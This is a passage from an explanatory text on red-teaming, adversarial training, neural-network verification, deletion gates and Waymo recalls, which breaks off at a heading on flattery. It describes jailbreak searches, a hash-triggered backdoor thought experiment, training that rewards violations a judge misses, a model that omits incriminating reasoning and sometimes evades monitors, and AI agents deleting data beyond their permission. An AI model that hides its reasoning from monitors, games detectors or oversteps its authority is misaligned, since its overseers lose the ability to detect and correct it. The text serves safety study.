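A search that finds no failures may mean that the system is safe or that the searchers weren't good enough, and it is hard to tell which. Paid attackers sent Anthropic's third design 569,000 queries without finding a method that made it answer every target question in full detail. Experts working outside that programme then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, though Cunningham and colleagues note that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

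Developers can check searchers the same way they check a judge, by training faults into a copy of the model and seeing how many the searchers find. If the searchers miss half of the planted faults, a clean result on the real model is weak evidence that it has no faults.

More computing power may help less than developers expect. If each further kind of failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, developers who search ten times as much will find only about three more kinds.

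Some failures are hard to find because no clues guide a search towards them. The Redwood researchers imagined a model that misbehaves only when the SHA-256 hash of its input begins with 80 zero bits. With 30 zero bits, about one input in a billion would trigger the misbehaviour. An assistant doing a million tasks a day would fail about once in three years, while a search of a million inputs would have a 99.9% chance of finding nothing. Near misses wouldn't help, because similar inputs have completely different hashes. Someone who could read the rule in the network's parameters might notice it, which is one reason to estimate risks by examining the network's internals.

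A successful search shows that a failure exists, but not how often ordinary users will cause it. The attacker may have needed 26 minutes to build one strange sentence that triggers it.

### When the fix misses the cause

Suppose the adversary discovers that the file assistant deletes the wrong folder when a name begins with a space. The developers train it on thousands of such names, and the failures stop. The assistant may have learned to check which folder a command will affect before running it. Or it may have learned only to be careful with leading spaces, and could still delete the wrong folder when a name begins with a hyphen. Retesting it on more names with leading spaces cannot show which of these it learned.

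Redwood suspected that something similar had happened in its experiment. The classifier may have learned to be wary of the style of the contractors' examples without getting better at recognising injuries elsewhere. The contractors had mostly written borderline cases, so the training set contained few of the blatant injuries that mattered most.

OpenAI noticed a problem very close to the file assistant's in its coding models, which were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's own edits in the middle of a task. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. In figures that OwnYourAI reproduces from the card, the score for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.76 for the previous model to 0.88.

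OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting users' data, and Sol scored 0.83 on a test of this behavior, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. But according to the account Willison quotes, the mistake behind most of the July 2026 deletions involved no conflicting edit. Training a model to respect edits doesn't necessarily teach it to check what a command will delete.

The developers can better test whether training has addressed the cause by leaving some kinds of failure out of the training. They could train on leading spaces and hyphens, then test on shared folders and unusual backup programs. OpenAI similarly took half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests for Astra from an attacker whose prompts it had not used in training. Astra refused at high rates, which is good evidence that the training carried over to at least one new attacker.

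### Training against a detector

Adversarial training penalises the violations that the judge detects. A system can avoid the penalty by following the rule, or by breaking it in ways the judge doesn't detect.

Suppose the file assistant gets half a point for asking permission and loses a point for a deletion that the judge recognises as unauthorised. If the judge misses an unauthorised deletion because the task looks finished, the assistant gets a full point. Once the assistant happens to make deletions that the judge misses, training will favour them, even if the assistant doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

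Even if training only removes the violations the judge detects, it makes the judge less useful. Suppose the assistant breaks the rule in 1% of tasks and the judge detects nine in ten violations. After training removes all of those, the assistant still breaks the rule in 0.1% of tasks, but the judge reports no violations because it misses all the remaining ones. Its clean reports therefore no longer provide any reassurance.

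The danger is greatest when the detector reads a model's written reasoning, since a model can change what it writes without changing what it does. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI doesn't attribute these results to training against a detector, and its other tests found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But if a monitor of written reasoning raises fewer alarms about Astra, that may be partly because Astra leaves out more of the incriminating information.

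Developers can keep one detector out of training and use it only to decide which model to release. Suppose they have 100 trained versions, ten of them with a hidden fault, and the detector flags nine of the ten and no others. Of the 91 versions that pass, one is faulty, so choosing among them at random reduces the risk of releasing a faulty one from 10% to about 1%. If the developers instead trained all 100 versions until each one passed, the detector could no longer show which ones still had the fault.

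## Proving that a rule will be kept

A proof can cover every input, including those that tests and searches never tried, but it applies only when its assumptions are true. For the file assistant, developers could try to prove something about the learned network, about a sample of its tasks, or about the ordinary software around it.

### Bounding a network's output

Suppose a tiny network helps decide when to delete a temporary file. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1, a and b, and calculates

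h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

y = h₁ + h₂

The surrounding program deletes the file if y exceeds 1.5. The developers want to prove that this never happens. They can't test every case, because a and b can take infinitely many values.

Interval bound propagation replaces each number with the range it must lie in. Since a and b lie between 0 and 1, a − b lies between −1 and 1, which puts h₁ between 0 and 1. The same holds for h₂, so y lies between 0 and 2. Because 2 is more than 1.5, the proof fails.

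The network is still safe. If a − b is positive, b − a is negative, so at least one of h₁ and h₂ is always 0 and y never exceeds 1. The interval method doesn't account for this link, so it allows for h₁ and h₂ both being 1. With exact arithmetic, any rule the method proves is true, but it can fail to prove some true rules.

Splitting the ranges at 0.5 repairs the proof:

- If a and b are both at most 0.5, h₁ and h₂ are each at most 0.5, so y is at most 1.
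- If a and b are both at least 0.5, they again differ by at most 0.5, with the same result.
- If a is at least 0.5 and b at most 0.5, b − a cannot be positive. Then h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1.
- If b is at least 0.5 and a at most 0.5, h₁ is 0 and y is at most 1.

The rule therefore holds for every possible input. Engineers call this method branch and bound. Halving the range of each input gives four cases for two inputs but would give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for 1,000 inputs, so practical tools use tighter bounds and choose carefully what to split. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this family can make "stupid mistakes" when their bounds are too wide, but that they work well in practice.

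### What verifiers could handle in 2026

An annual competition tests such tools. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a rule, and a tool has a limited time to prove that the network keeps the rule on all of those inputs or to find a counterexample. In 2026, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

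The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters and classified photographs. The tools had to determine whether small changes to between one and all 150,528 of its input values could change the classification. Most networks were far smaller. Each network in one set of 45, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, has 300 neurons and five inputs. The competition also included transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but the designers of one set deliberately kept the networks narrow and only two or three layers deep.

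Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. One network from a set of image classifiers trained this way classified 57% of test images correctly. The verification program α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35% of test images that the network's answer was correct and that no small change to the image would alter it. Across 60,000 such checks on six networks, the program ran out of time on 5%, even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check.

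Nearly a third of the main track's problems involved sentences. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies the list, for instance to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The proofs cover every point in a box drawn around a sentence and its rewordings. They cover neither the language model that produced the numbers nor any rewording that falls outside the box. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) write in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that verification of whole language models still relies mainly on probing and testing.

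Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In a common number format, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences and behave differently in deployment from what was proved. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Such networks are unlikely to arise by accident, but a supplier could build one to get harmful behavior past a verifier.

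### Guarantees from data

When a network is too large to verify, developers can still derive a guarantee from a sample of its tasks. In 2019 the computer scientist Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. Such an algorithm promises that

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a(D) is the system that the algorithm produces from it, and g measures unwanted behaviour, with anything up to 0 being acceptable. For the file assistant, g could be its failure rate minus the highest rate its developers tolerate. A typical algorithm has four steps:

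1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate system.
3. Use the other part to calculate an upper limit on g that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the limit is at most 0, and otherwise report that no solution was found.

The split is necessary because a candidate chosen for doing well on some data looks better on that data than it really is. The option of returning nothing is just as important, because no algorithm can be guaranteed to find a safe system in every dataset, but one that can return nothing can be guaranteed to rarely return an unsafe system.

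How much data this takes depends on the formula for the upper limit. Hoeffding's inequality is a simple one that works for any harm measured on a scale from 0 to 1. It adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the average harm in n tasks. With δ at 5% and no harm in the data, developers need about 15,000 tasks to show that average harm is below 1%, and 1.5 trillion to show that it is below one in a million. With the rule of three, they need only 3 million tasks for the one-in-a-million limit, because that rule uses the fact that a violation either happens or doesn't.

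The 5% means that if 100 companies each ran such an algorithm, up to five of them on average could receive a system that exceeds the limit, and those companies could not tell from the result.

Conformal risk control, developed by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, adjusts one setting of a finished system. For the file assistant, this could be how certain it must be of the user's wishes before it deletes something without asking. The developers take n tasks with known right answers, score the loss on each from 0 to 1, and choose the lowest level of certainty for which

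(total loss on the n tasks + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

Adding 1 treats the next task as the worst case. If that task was as likely as any other to be left out of the sample, and if demanding more certainty never increases the loss, the expected loss on it is at most α. For an α of one in a million, the developers need at least 999,999 tasks, even if none of them has a violation.

Teams in the 2026 competition used related methods on networks too large for an exact proof. Ladner and colleagues note that these methods give only probabilistic guarantees. The methods also require data that represent future use. If a new backup program starts putting spaces in front of folder names, a guarantee calculated from last month's tasks no longer applies, and no one could tell this from the formula.

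### A gate in front of the delete command

With a shield, the deletion rule can hold without any assumption about future tasks or about the network. Robot engineers use shields to enforce rules such as not touching the stove, as Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, explain. For the file assistant, the shield is a gate with three properties:

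- Files can disappear only through the gate.
- The gate carries out a deletion only if the record contains the owner's permission for that file.
- The assistant cannot change the gate or the record.

Every deletion went through the gate, so the record contained a permission that the assistant did not put there. Therefore no file is deleted without permission.

This proof doesn't depend on the assistant's parameters or training. It holds even if the assistant attempts a forbidden deletion in every task. Users would then see a million refusals a day but no losses. The gate would also have stopped GPT-5.6 from cleaning up three virtual machines when the user had given permission only for three others.

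Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, prove a more general version for agents that keep learning while in use. Over n actions, the probability that an agent ever exceeds its authority is at most

δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

The terms are the probabilities that the gate misjudges what an action does, that something bypasses the gate, and that someone swaps the rules without changing their digital fingerprint. None of these depends on what the agent has learned. A badly mistaken agent becomes overcautious or inefficient, but it gains no authority.

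### Ways around the gate

The deletion proof fails if an assistant can destroy a file in other ways. It could overwrite the file with an empty one, encrypt it and lose the key, or run a script that contains the delete command. It could also move the file to a temporary folder and then empty that folder, two steps that each look harmless on their own.

A gate that checks command names misses most of this. It might also have missed the July 2026 deletions, because a command to remove a temporary folder looks harmless even when the setting it relies on points to the user's home folder. Qin and colleagues therefore check an action's effect. They tested several versions of their gate against 32 disguised actions. The version that used a list of forbidden words let 75% through, while one that traced which file an action really opened let none through.

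Even if the 32 attacks were a random sample of all possible ones, that result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 9%. Qin and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how to build a reliable effect checker for arbitrary commands and scripts. Backups that the assistant can't reach are a simpler defence, since an older copy survives whatever the assistant does to the file.

The record of permissions can be a weak point too. If the assistant reads "clear out the old stuff" and writes the permission itself, the permission check won't catch its misunderstandings. So the user has to confirm a list of files instead, but users who see such lists all day may stop reading them.

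Ramnauth and colleagues describe a general trade-off between how much a safeguard covers and how strictly it enforces its rules. The deletion gate is strict but narrow. No program can check a rule such as "be empathetic" against a record. For small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils at school, the researchers used a second component to monitor the conversation and correct its course. They do not claim that it provides an absolute guarantee.

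### Duties that blocking cannot enforce

A gate works by stopping an action, and when a system neglects a duty there is no action to stop. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, looked at how often this matters. They took runs in which AI agents had written working code for real software projects, and had GPT-5.6 Sol find out why many of them failed the security tests. The percentages are shares of all the runs with working code:

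| Agent's model | Failed the security tests | Took a forbidden action | Left a duty undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 33.5% | 45.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80.8% | 30.0% | 56.9% |

A gate that blocked every forbidden action would still have left all the runs in the last column unsafe, including the few that had both problems. In one of them, the agent added a "remember me" option to a backup program but no check for expired sessions, so old logins kept working. A model labelled the runs, so the exact split depends on its judgments, but the shares are large enough that moderate errors would still leave many unsafe runs that no gate could have stopped.

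Developers can turn some duties into prohibitions. A gate that only blocks actions cannot enforce "remove the temporary copy of the customer's data", but it can stop the agent from closing the task while a temporary copy exists. A timer could also remove the copy after an hour without involving the agent. Both solutions require somebody to think of the duty in advance.

When nobody can list the duties, developers may use a learned guard, which makes mistakes of its own. Feng and colleagues tested guards on 240 runs, half of which had one to five duties left undone. The best existing model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 49% of the missing duties. A guard they trained for the purpose found 58%, but it gave a complete and correct list for only 22% of the runs with missing duties and raised a false alarm in 11% of the runs with none missing. When this guard reviewed another agent's work on 186 tasks,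 the share completed securely rose from 6.5% to 15.1%, which is a large improvement but still very far from a guarantee.

### When two checks miss the same case

Developers can multiply the miss rates of two checks to estimate how often both will miss, but only if the checks' errors are independent. Models trained on similar data tend to miss the same cases. Even checks with nothing in common can miss the same cases, because some cases are hard for any check.

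Suppose 1% of forbidden actions are hard to recognise, and each of two checks misses one in ten of those and none of the rest. Each check then misses one forbidden action in 1,000. Both checks miss one in 100 of the hard cases, which is one forbidden action in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate of one in a million found by multiplying their overall miss rates.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, see no feasible way to confirm that two checks fail independently. To show by testing that the checks together miss no more than one forbidden action in a million, developers would need about 3 million forbidden actions, the same number they would need without assuming independence. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under a self-driving taxi, and ask whether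 any test set would have included it.

If a guard is very simple, engineers can estimate the chance that it contains any fault at all, rather than how often it fails. Suppose they put this chance at one in 1,000 for the deletion gate, and the assistant attempts a forbidden deletion once in a million tasks. A violation requires both an attempt and a faulty gate, so its probability is at most one in a billion per task. The two probabilities can be multiplied here because whether the gate has a fault doesn't depend on which request arrives. But the result averages over the engineers' uncertainty about whether the gate is faulty. If it is, it might let through a violation every day.

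### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend such proofs from narrow rules to AI systems that act in the wider world. Their approach combines three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier provides a proof, or a proven limit on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

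The deletion gate is a small example of this approach. Its world model is the claim that files disappear only through the gate, and its specification is that no file disappears without permission. Without the world model, a proof could cover only which commands the assistant issues, not what happens to the files.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence, and compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers had a deeper theory, the collapse rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

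A common objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can state its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proven safe in the model will stay safe for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is the same formula as for the assistant's chance of a day without violations. For a 99% chance of a year without a violation, ε would have to be about one in 36 billion per task, the same failure rate the assistant would have needed without any proof. With the proof, the description of the assistant's surroundings has to be that reliable, instead of the assistant itself. This helps a great deal when the surroundings are a file store, which engineers designed and can inspect, but much less when they include an economy.

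Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that could carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. But people might still be unable to read or check such a model. Finally, they reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is true, and it is a reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are accurate enough for a guarantee.

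Human behaviour is especially hard to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of it could be both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and proving that the rule holds in every case. The deletion gate works this way, since its proof holds whatever users type.

Writing the specification can be as hard as building the model. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, developers would need a definition of harm and a way to work out how advice would affect someone's life. Even with a perfect model of physics, they could not determine whether a new molecule is toxic without also knowing facts about human cells.

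Bloomfield and Rushby call these proposals speculative, and research from 2026 supports that judgment for general-purpose AI. Verifiers can handle networks of modest size, but developers still rely mostly on tests to check large language models. The work by Qin and colleagues comes closest to the full scheme for an AI agent, but it depends on an effect checker that nobody knows how to build for arbitrary programs.

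### What cheaper proofs change

AI has greatly reduced the effort of writing the proof, which is one part of the work. Every step in a formal proof follows fixed rules, so a small program can check the whole proof, and nobody needs to trust the person or AI that wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues had expected such progress to make verification substantially easier.

AI can also write the verifiers. Two researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It solved 3,108 problems, and the organisers list no wrong answers for it. Confidence in Vibecheck rests on those results, not on a proof that its code is correct. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, which would make the quality of a tool's code much less important.

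A checker cannot determine whether the proven statement is the one people care about. Suppose an AI proves that the assistant never calls the delete function without permission. Even if the proof is flawless, the assistant can still destroy a file's contents by overwriting them. A proof can also rest on contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows, including that the assistant is safe.

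Bloomfield and Rushby describe a popular method in which a language model also writes the formal statement. The model translates a plain-language requirement into formal language, a verification tool reports errors, and the model revises its translation until the tool finds none. This removes inconsistencies, but the model could also eliminate the errors by weakening the requirement. Someone who knows the rule's purpose still has to read the final version and decide whether it matches the intended requirement.

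### Programs that nobody can check

No method can decide for every program whether it will ever delete a file without permission. Suppose such a method existed. Take any program that cannot delete files, and add a final command that deletes one without permission. The extended program breaks the rule exactly when the original program finishes. The method could therefore be used to determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

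Despite this result, known as undecidability, developers can still check the one program they intend to release, because they can choose how to write it. A checker that outputs either "safe" or "unknown" can be completely reliable. It will reject some harmless programs, which developers then have to rewrite in a form the checker can handle.

A program might search for a counterexample to an unsolved mathematical conjecture and delete a user's folder if it finds one. Perhaps nobody can say whether this program will ever break the rule, because that depends on whether the conjecture is true. But if its delete command has to pass through the gate, the program keeps the rule either way, so the proof for the gate doesn't need to predict what the program will do.

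Qin and colleagues use the same freedom when they let an agent invent new skills. The agent must build each skill from approved steps, with a limited number of choices and repetitions, so the gate can calculate in advance the most a skill could do. A single pass through a neural network avoids undecidability because it consists of a fixed number of calculations on numbers with a fixed number of digits. In principle, checking every input would settle any question about the pass, but for a large network this would take far too long.

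### Assurance by design

Aircraft software meets much stricter limits than testing alone could establish. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers achieve this by examining how a system is built until they have good reason to believe it has few or no faults. The engineers list what could go wrong and write requirements that prevent it. They then check that the specification meets the requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that nothing else in the program is harmful.

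That confidence lets the same amount of testing support a longer forecast. After n hours without a failure, someone who knows nothing else about a system should expect only a 9% chance of another 10n hours without one. But if engineers were already 95% confident that the system has no faults, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude, another 10n hours without a failure are likely. For the deletion gate, about 37 days of testing without a failure would then be enough to expect a year without one, and that year would support an even longer forecast. Phil Koopman objects that this approach exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree but reply that the risk must already be tolerable on the first day.

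Engineers cannot examine a learned network in this way, because its behaviour comes from training rather than a readable design. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend trusting it as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components. In nuclear plants, which they take as a model, one system runs the plant efficiently, another keeps it within a safe range, and a third shuts it down if it leaves that range. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strictest standard, while the other two make emergency shutdowns rare. A file assistant could similarly have a well-trained model, a second model that checks doubtful deletions, and a gate that enforces the rule but rarely has to stop users.

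This works best when the guard can assess the situation without a learned component. The deletion gate only has to read a record, but a guard for a self-driving car has to locate pedestrians. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona detected a woman walking with a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. Its software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that used the same information would have been no better at predicting the collision. Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own fenced-off track.

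Faultless components can also cause harm together. Suppose a user allows the assistant to delete a file because a backup exists, but the backup program is set to remove copies of files that are no longer on the computer. The gate and the backup program both work as specified, yet the file and its backup are both lost. Engineers have to foresee such combinations, which is feasible for a system with one function. A general-purpose assistant may receive any task a user can think of, so nobody can list all its hazards in advance. For such systems, Bloomfield and Rushby put more weight on resilience, the ability to recover after something goes wrong.

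## Recalling or correcting a system already in use

Recovering from a failure often means taking a faulty system at least partly out of use. In a recall, the developer withdraws, disables or corrects a defective system that people are already using. Software recalls seldom involve sending anything back. ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the article, which said Waymo was pulling almost 4,000 cars off the road. The cars kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets.

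### From the first report to normal use

A complete recall has six steps:

1. Somebody notices violations and reports them.
2. The developers trace the violations to a defect.
3. They restrict the system so that it no longer meets the conditions that cause violations, or they switch it off.
4. They repair the defect.
5. They retest the repaired system.
6. They restore normal use.

Suppose three users of the file assistant complain about lost folders. The developers replay the tasks in a sandbox and find that all three folder names began with a space. They switch off deletion for such folders, correct the assistant, test it and switch deletion back on. Developers who fear serious harm can restrict the system before looking for the cause, because a restriction may take minutes and a diagnosis may take weeks.

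After repairing the system, the developers replay the tasks that went wrong, along with similar ones, to check the repair. To find out whether the repair has broken something else, they also have to repeat the test on 3 million ordinary tasks.

### Violations before removal

The harm a defect does before it is gone depends on three numbers:

violations before removal = daily uses × failure rate × days to detect and withdraw

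If the developers of the file assistant need five days, an error that occurs once in a million tasks costs

1,000,000 × 0.000001 × 5 = 5 violations

and a defect that occurs once in 10,000 tasks costs

1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 5 = 500 violations

The formula takes the number of days as given, but rare defects usually take longer to notice. Suppose one in ten users who lose a folder reports it, and the developers recognise a defect at the third report. That report comes after about 30 violations on average, whatever the failure rate, which takes about seven hours at 100 violations a day and a month at one a day. If removing the defect takes another two days, the common defect causes about 230 violations in total and the rare one about 32.

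Faster removal therefore helps most with common defects. If removal took an hour instead of two days, the totals would be about 34 for the common defect and 30 for the rare one. Better reporting helps most with rare defects. If every user reported a lost folder but removal still took two days, the totals would be 203 and 5.

### Defects and scattered errors

These figures are based on the assumption that the violations share a cause. If the assistant's one violation a day comes from chance errors spread over all its tasks, the developers have no particular condition to switch off or fault to repair. They could restore the previous version, but it probably makes chance errors too. Repairs also help little if the violations come from many different unusual situations, because each repair removes only a small part of the failure rate.

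For scattered errors, the developers have other options. They can tolerate deletions that users can undo in ten minutes. They can compensate the seven or so users a year who lose a folder for good, at a cost of about $73,000. Or they can block forbidden deletions with a gate.

Even for a repeatable defect, switching the whole system off may do more harm than the defect. If an assistant does a million tasks a day, each worth 50 cents to users, a day without it costs them $500,000. A defect that deletes 100 folders a day costs them about $20,500, if each deletion takes $5 of the user's time and has a 2% chance of causing a $10,000 loss. If the defect occurs in every task involving a folder whose name begins with a space, and in no other tasks, switching off only those 100 tasks costs users $50 a day. This comparison is reasonable for lost folders but not for a fault that could kill someone.

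### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's recalls in 2026 followed this pattern of partial restriction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes the events leading to the first freeway recall. On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. A company safety committee began reviewing the events the next day and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it tracked and responded to closures.

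On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until the company had found and addressed the causes. A higher safety board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June.

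The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all those able to drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect, as one would expect of identical copies. In a version of the filing dated 17 June, Waymo described the repair in general terms and promised details once it was in place. It gave those details in the amended version of 2 July. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation by 29 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures earlier and to let remote staff help a car that had entered one.

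Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the later recall documents, reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. A day later, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

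California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November. The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five of the company's 13 areas where it had offered freeway trips. On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes.

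The second November recall followed a collision. A car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished the repair for this problem on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. It was still working on a repair for the closed lanes.

The two freeway recalls have different vehicle counts because they cover different groups of cars. The June figure of 3,871 includes only cars that ran the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system and could use freeways without a driver. The November figure of 4,488, which Rivers gives for each of that month's recalls, appears to cover the whole fleet, including cars with the sixth-generation system. Waymo's recalls from December 2025 to November 2026 compare as follows.

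| Filed or reported | Fault | Vehicles | Repair at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Driving on before a stopped school bus had switched off its signals | 3,067 | Installed on all vehicles |
| 6 May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane | About 3,800 | Temporary limits on where and when cars drove |
| 12 June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | In development, with freeway driving suspended |
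| 19 November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | In development, with freeway driving suspended |
| 19 November 2026 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Complete |

### Whether the June repair worked

Waymo's June filing lists 13 entries into construction zones over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. There were 11 autumn incidents over 40 days. The similar totals don't show that the failure rate stayed the same, because Waymo had more cars by November and had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Without the number of closures the cars met in each period, nobody can calculate how much the June update helped. The autumn count also starts on 1 October, so it leaves out the first three months after the update.

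The update may have removed the particular causes that Waymo found in the spring. Waymo attributed the November recall to "unusual circumstances", and a spokesperson called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". But three cars entered the same closure on one day, which suggests a shared fault. The spring events were also clustered, with 12 of the 13 occurring on two days.

For construction workers, the defect is that a car drives into their closed lane, and the June repair did not stop that. The California DMV also found that earlier corrective measures had not ended the incursions. The file assistant's developers would be in a similar position if they trained it to handle leading spaces and it then failed on hyphens.

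Potter reports that before the DMV reopens the freeways, it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. By the rule of three, the company would need about 3,000 different closures without an incursion to show that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000. It can collect some of this evidence with trained specialists at the wheel, as it still does on freeways, and some in simulation. But a simulation built from known closures may leave out a new arrangement of cones that would confuse the software.

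The timing of the incidents also affected how quickly Waymo reacted. In May, seven cars made the mistake on one day, and the company restricted freeway driving the next day. In autumn, the first incidents were spread over five weeks, and 47 days passed between 1 October and the nationwide pause. A pause on 6 November, the day after the incident near Burlingame, would have prevented at least the three incidents on 9 November.

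### School buses, floods and smoke

People outside the company noticed an earlier defect. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 in response to media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses and asked the company to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off hours. On 24 November, NHTSA wrote to ask Waymo whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

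Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The earliest affected software was released on 20 August 2025, which suggests that an update introduced the defect. Waymo had installed a fix on every car by mid-November, so the defect was on the road for about three months.

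That repair is now in doubt as well. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA did so because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Such queries are not unusual. NHTSA opened one into an unrelated recall based on 20 reports (*Recall 23V-413 Post Remedy Failures*, 2025).

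*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026. This is some evidence that a later change worked, but it is weaker than a count of violations, because somebody has to see a violation and act on it before Waymo is cited, and because school buses run much less in summer.

When Waymo's cars were found to be at risk of driving into floodwater, the company restricted where and when they could drive before it had a full remedy. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that an empty car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio on 20 April 2026. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars may slow for deep water on faster roads but not stop. By 20 April, Waymo had updated its maps and tightened the weather limits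 on all affected cars. NHTSA accepted this as an interim measure and told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

Another robotaxi company, Amazon's Zoox, recalled its software in July 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke*, reports that NHTSA had recently called on the industry to improve how driverless cars respond to emergencies. These recalls concerned smoke, floods, school buses and closed lanes, which are conditions that engineers can name, recreate and program a car to avoid. None concerned random errors in ordinary driving.

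### Flattery in GPT-4o

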